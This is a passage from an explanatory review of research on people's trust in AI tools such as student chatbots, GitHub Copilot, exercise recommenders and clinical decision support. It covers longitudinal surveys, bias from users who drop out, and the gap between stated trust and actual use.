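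The two kinds of trust were hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.82. Only about a third of the variation in one was independent of the other, and the model had to base its comparison on that third. Despite the 0.06, students who saw a chatbot as honest and well-meaning did tend to be keener to use it. Human-like trust had a correlation of 0.64 with intention to use, but the model attributes nearly all of that to system-like trust. Some of the questions also overlap, since a student who agrees that a chatbot gives helpful support will naturally call it useful.

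On average, students rated one statement about chatbots' functionality 4.00 out of 5, but one about reliability 2.58 and one about integrity 2.83. They seem to think chatbots can do a lot but can't be counted on.

Human-like trust may matter less for an exercise recommender than for a chatbot. Pitts and Motamedi cite earlier research in which human-like trust had more influence for Facebook and system-like trust had more influence for Microsoft Excel. A program that displays a list of exercises is probably closer to Excel, unless its designers give it a name and a voice.

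In another student survey, *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), trust had no significant direct effect on intention to use a chatbot. It worked indirectly, because students who trusted the chatbot found it more useful and easier to use. This is compatible with the strong link between trust and intention that Pitts and Motamedi found. They treated usefulness as a separate outcome and not as a step towards intention, so their 0.71 may include the indirect effect.

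Trust may also matter less than usefulness for what people do. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) analysed answers from 1,254 students, lecturers and administrative staff. The coefficient linking current AI use to perceived usefulness was 0.32, while those for people's sense of their own competence and for trust were 0.27 and 0.11. This fits Kohn and colleagues' finding that trust ratings and behaviour were loosely connected in laboratory research.

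### Trust over months and years

Studies that return to the same people can show how trust changes, which a single survey can't. They have not found that trust simply rises or falls as people become more familiar with a system.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* surveyed the same 71 programming students three times as they learned about and used GitHub Copilot. Their average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 before a lecture on it to 3.08 afterwards and 3.15 after a ten-day project. Yet individual students differed, and after the project 39% said their trust had risen and 37% said it had fallen. Besides incorrect code, many of those whose trust fell mentioned having to do part of the work themselves. Among students whose trust hadn't changed, 29% said Copilot had performed as they expected, which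 fits the laboratory finding that surprising errors reduce trust the most.

The lecture, which also bears on the railway study, covered how such tools work and showed Copilot getting things both right and wrong. Agreement with a statement about predicting Copilot, which included the words "I understand how it behaves", rose by about one point, from 2.59 to 3.58. Overall trust rose by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that understanding a tool doesn't always build trust, and may instead help people recognize when to doubt it.

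*From “usefulness” to “dependence”* (Zhang, 2026), the longest study of the same people, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Their average trust in AI language models, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.38, 3.96, 3.92 and 4.49. Trust fell by about half a standard deviation and later recovered. Zhang interprets this as early trust, then adjustment to reality, then a more settled trust. But the models students used also changed over those 18 months, so the recovery could equally reflect better tools.

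There are reasons to be cautious about the data. All 524 students completed every survey, which is very unusual for a study of this length, even when participants receive small payments. Four in five were women, nearly all studied humanities or social sciences, and Zhang included only students who had already used AI.

In *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption*, Polyportis (2024) found that ChatGPT use fell significantly over time among 222 Dutch students.

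Trust in a tool for one purpose may not extend to another. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *From Novelty to Normalisation*, surveyed students and staff at Ulster University each February from 2024 to 2026. Their table shows 2,023 responses, though the paper gives a total of 1,665, which omits non-teaching staff. Experience with AI text generators rose in every group, yet trust in AI for marking stayed low. Each year, nearly half strongly disagreed that they trusted it, and only about 10% agreed. Students' belief that AI has value in education fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale between 2025 and 2026, even as their experience grew.

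Marking is similar to recommending exercises a pupil is ready for, since both involve judging her work. A pupil who happily asks a chatbot for explanations may therefore still object when a program decides she is not ready for the next chapter.

### People who stopped using the system

Surveys of current users miss people who have stopped using a system. In a cybersecurity course described in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 168 students (57% of respondents) said they had stopped using the AI tutor or used it less as the semester went on. A survey of only the students still using it heavily at the end would have missed more than half of the respondents.

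To see how much this can distort the result, suppose 100 pupils start with an average trust of 60 out of 100 in an exercise recommender.

| Pupil's experience | Pupils | Trust after a term | Still using the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good exercises | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Several bad exercises | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Average trust among all 100 has fallen to 51, but among the 70 who still use the program it is 60, the same as at the start. A company that surveys only its current users would conclude that the bad exercises had done no harm.

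Distrust isn't the only reason people stop using a system, though. Some cybersecurity students complained that the tutor gave generic advice or repeated steps that had confused them. Thirteen had switched to other help, such as the course's online chat or another chatbot. Others had outgrown it, and one no longer needed it for help with syntax. Students who leave because they have learned enough may still trust the tutor, so measuring trust only among the remaining users could underestimate it for the class as a whole.

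Several studies of everyday use recruited people who had already chosen to use AI. For *Game-Changer or Hype?*, Levy-Nadav, Shamir-Inbal and Blau interviewed 17 secondary school teachers twice, six to eight months apart. All of them had taken up generative AI on their own initiative, so the sample did not include teachers who had tried it and given up before the study began.

Laboratory experiments are less likely to miss people who don't use the system. In the housing experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, people who never asked the recommender for advice still filled in the trust questionnaire. The railway study partly avoids the problem too, because signallers can't leave the workstation when they dislike the software. One signaller chose not to use ARS during his session, and the observer still recorded him. The Ulster surveys invited the whole university, so former AI users could answer.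 But each year's sample was new, so the surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

Schools could easily survey pupils who have stopped using a learning program. The program already records who no longer opens it, and a teacher could ask those pupils the same questions as everyone else, along with why they stopped.

### Rules, reputation and risk

At work, the organisation can affect how much people use a system, whatever they think of it. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues studied 1,043 teachers at government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka who used an AI tool for lesson planning. Schools required written lesson plans, and teachers used the tool partly to meet this requirement. A teacher who downloads a plan for the school's records does not necessarily trust it to guide a lesson.

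Human reviewers had checked the plans before teachers used them. The English plans were highly reliable, but those in Kannada, the local language, needed extensive editing. Teachers corrected them using their own knowledge and help from colleagues. Similarly, in the experiment on insect photographs, people who knew the subject noticed errors that novices missed.

Trust seems to be rising slowly among educators more generally. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2025), a survey of 554 educators, found that trust in AI tools was growing, though respondents remained cautious.

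In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 57 clinicians in acute care reported less trust in AI for sicker patients. For stable patients on a ward, 75% trusted it somewhat or strongly. This fell to 47% for ward patients who were getting worse and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care, while strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%.

This effect fits the view of Mayer and colleagues that people weigh trust against risk, and laboratory studies in which participants lose only simulated milk can't show it. The effect may also reflect good calibration, if AI does make more mistakes with unstable patients.

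Clinicians also rely on an institution's judgement. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants wanted their hospital's endorsement and evidence from local patients before they would trust AI. One senior cardiologist said it must "prove that it works safely in our patients". Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, found that patients and clinicians trusted institutions highly but had little trust in commercial AI companies. Parents could likewise trust a school but not the company whose recommender it has bought. If the recommender then performs badly, they may trust the school less.

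Clinicians, like signallers, value understanding, and 79% in the acute-care survey said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports, from interviews at a Danish online clinic, that clinicians first made sense of the model, then weighed the risks and finally decided under what conditions to rely on it. This order differs from the one in Muir's theory. But the clinicians were recalling how their trust had formed, and people tend to describe their decisions as more orderly than they were.

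### Accuracy and the order of events

Field researchers can't tell whether people's trust in a system is well calibrated without a record of its accuracy. Neither the chatbot survey nor the Zhang study measured how often the AI had been right for each student. Yang and colleagues could estimate how much reliability affects trust because they set the system's reliability themselves. The student surveys can't provide that estimate, because students used whichever tools they liked for whatever they needed, and nobody marked the answers.

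Researchers also measure trust more often than they observe what people do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, but only 11 documented favourable changes in clinicians' behaviour.

Even when trust and use rise together, it is hard to say which came first. People may use a tool because they trust it, trust it because using it went well, or do both because they like new technology. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* proposes that knowledge of AI leads to trust, which leads to confidence in one's studies and then to continued use. Its data cover only existing users at a single point in time, and the paper describes this order as an assumption.

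Following people over time helps show whether trust affects their use of AI, but it isn't always enough. In Zhang's study, students with higher trust in June 2024 had a stronger intention to continue using AI in December 2025, with a coefficient of 0.40. Trust was measured first, so the later intention can't have caused it. But the analysis didn't adjust for how strongly students already intended to continue in June 2024. A student who was enthusiastic about AI from the start would score high on both trust and later intention, even if her trust had no influence on her plans.

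A school could get closer to an answer mostly with records it already has. The program logs which recommendations each pupil accepts, and a teacher could judge whether a random sample of them were suitable. If pupils rated their trust every fortnight, including those who had stopped using the program, researchers could see whether trust fell after a run of unsuitable exercises or whether pupils had already begun to use the program less. They still couldn't rule out a cause that affects both, such as a pupil losing interest in mathematics, without an experiment that varies the recommendations at random.
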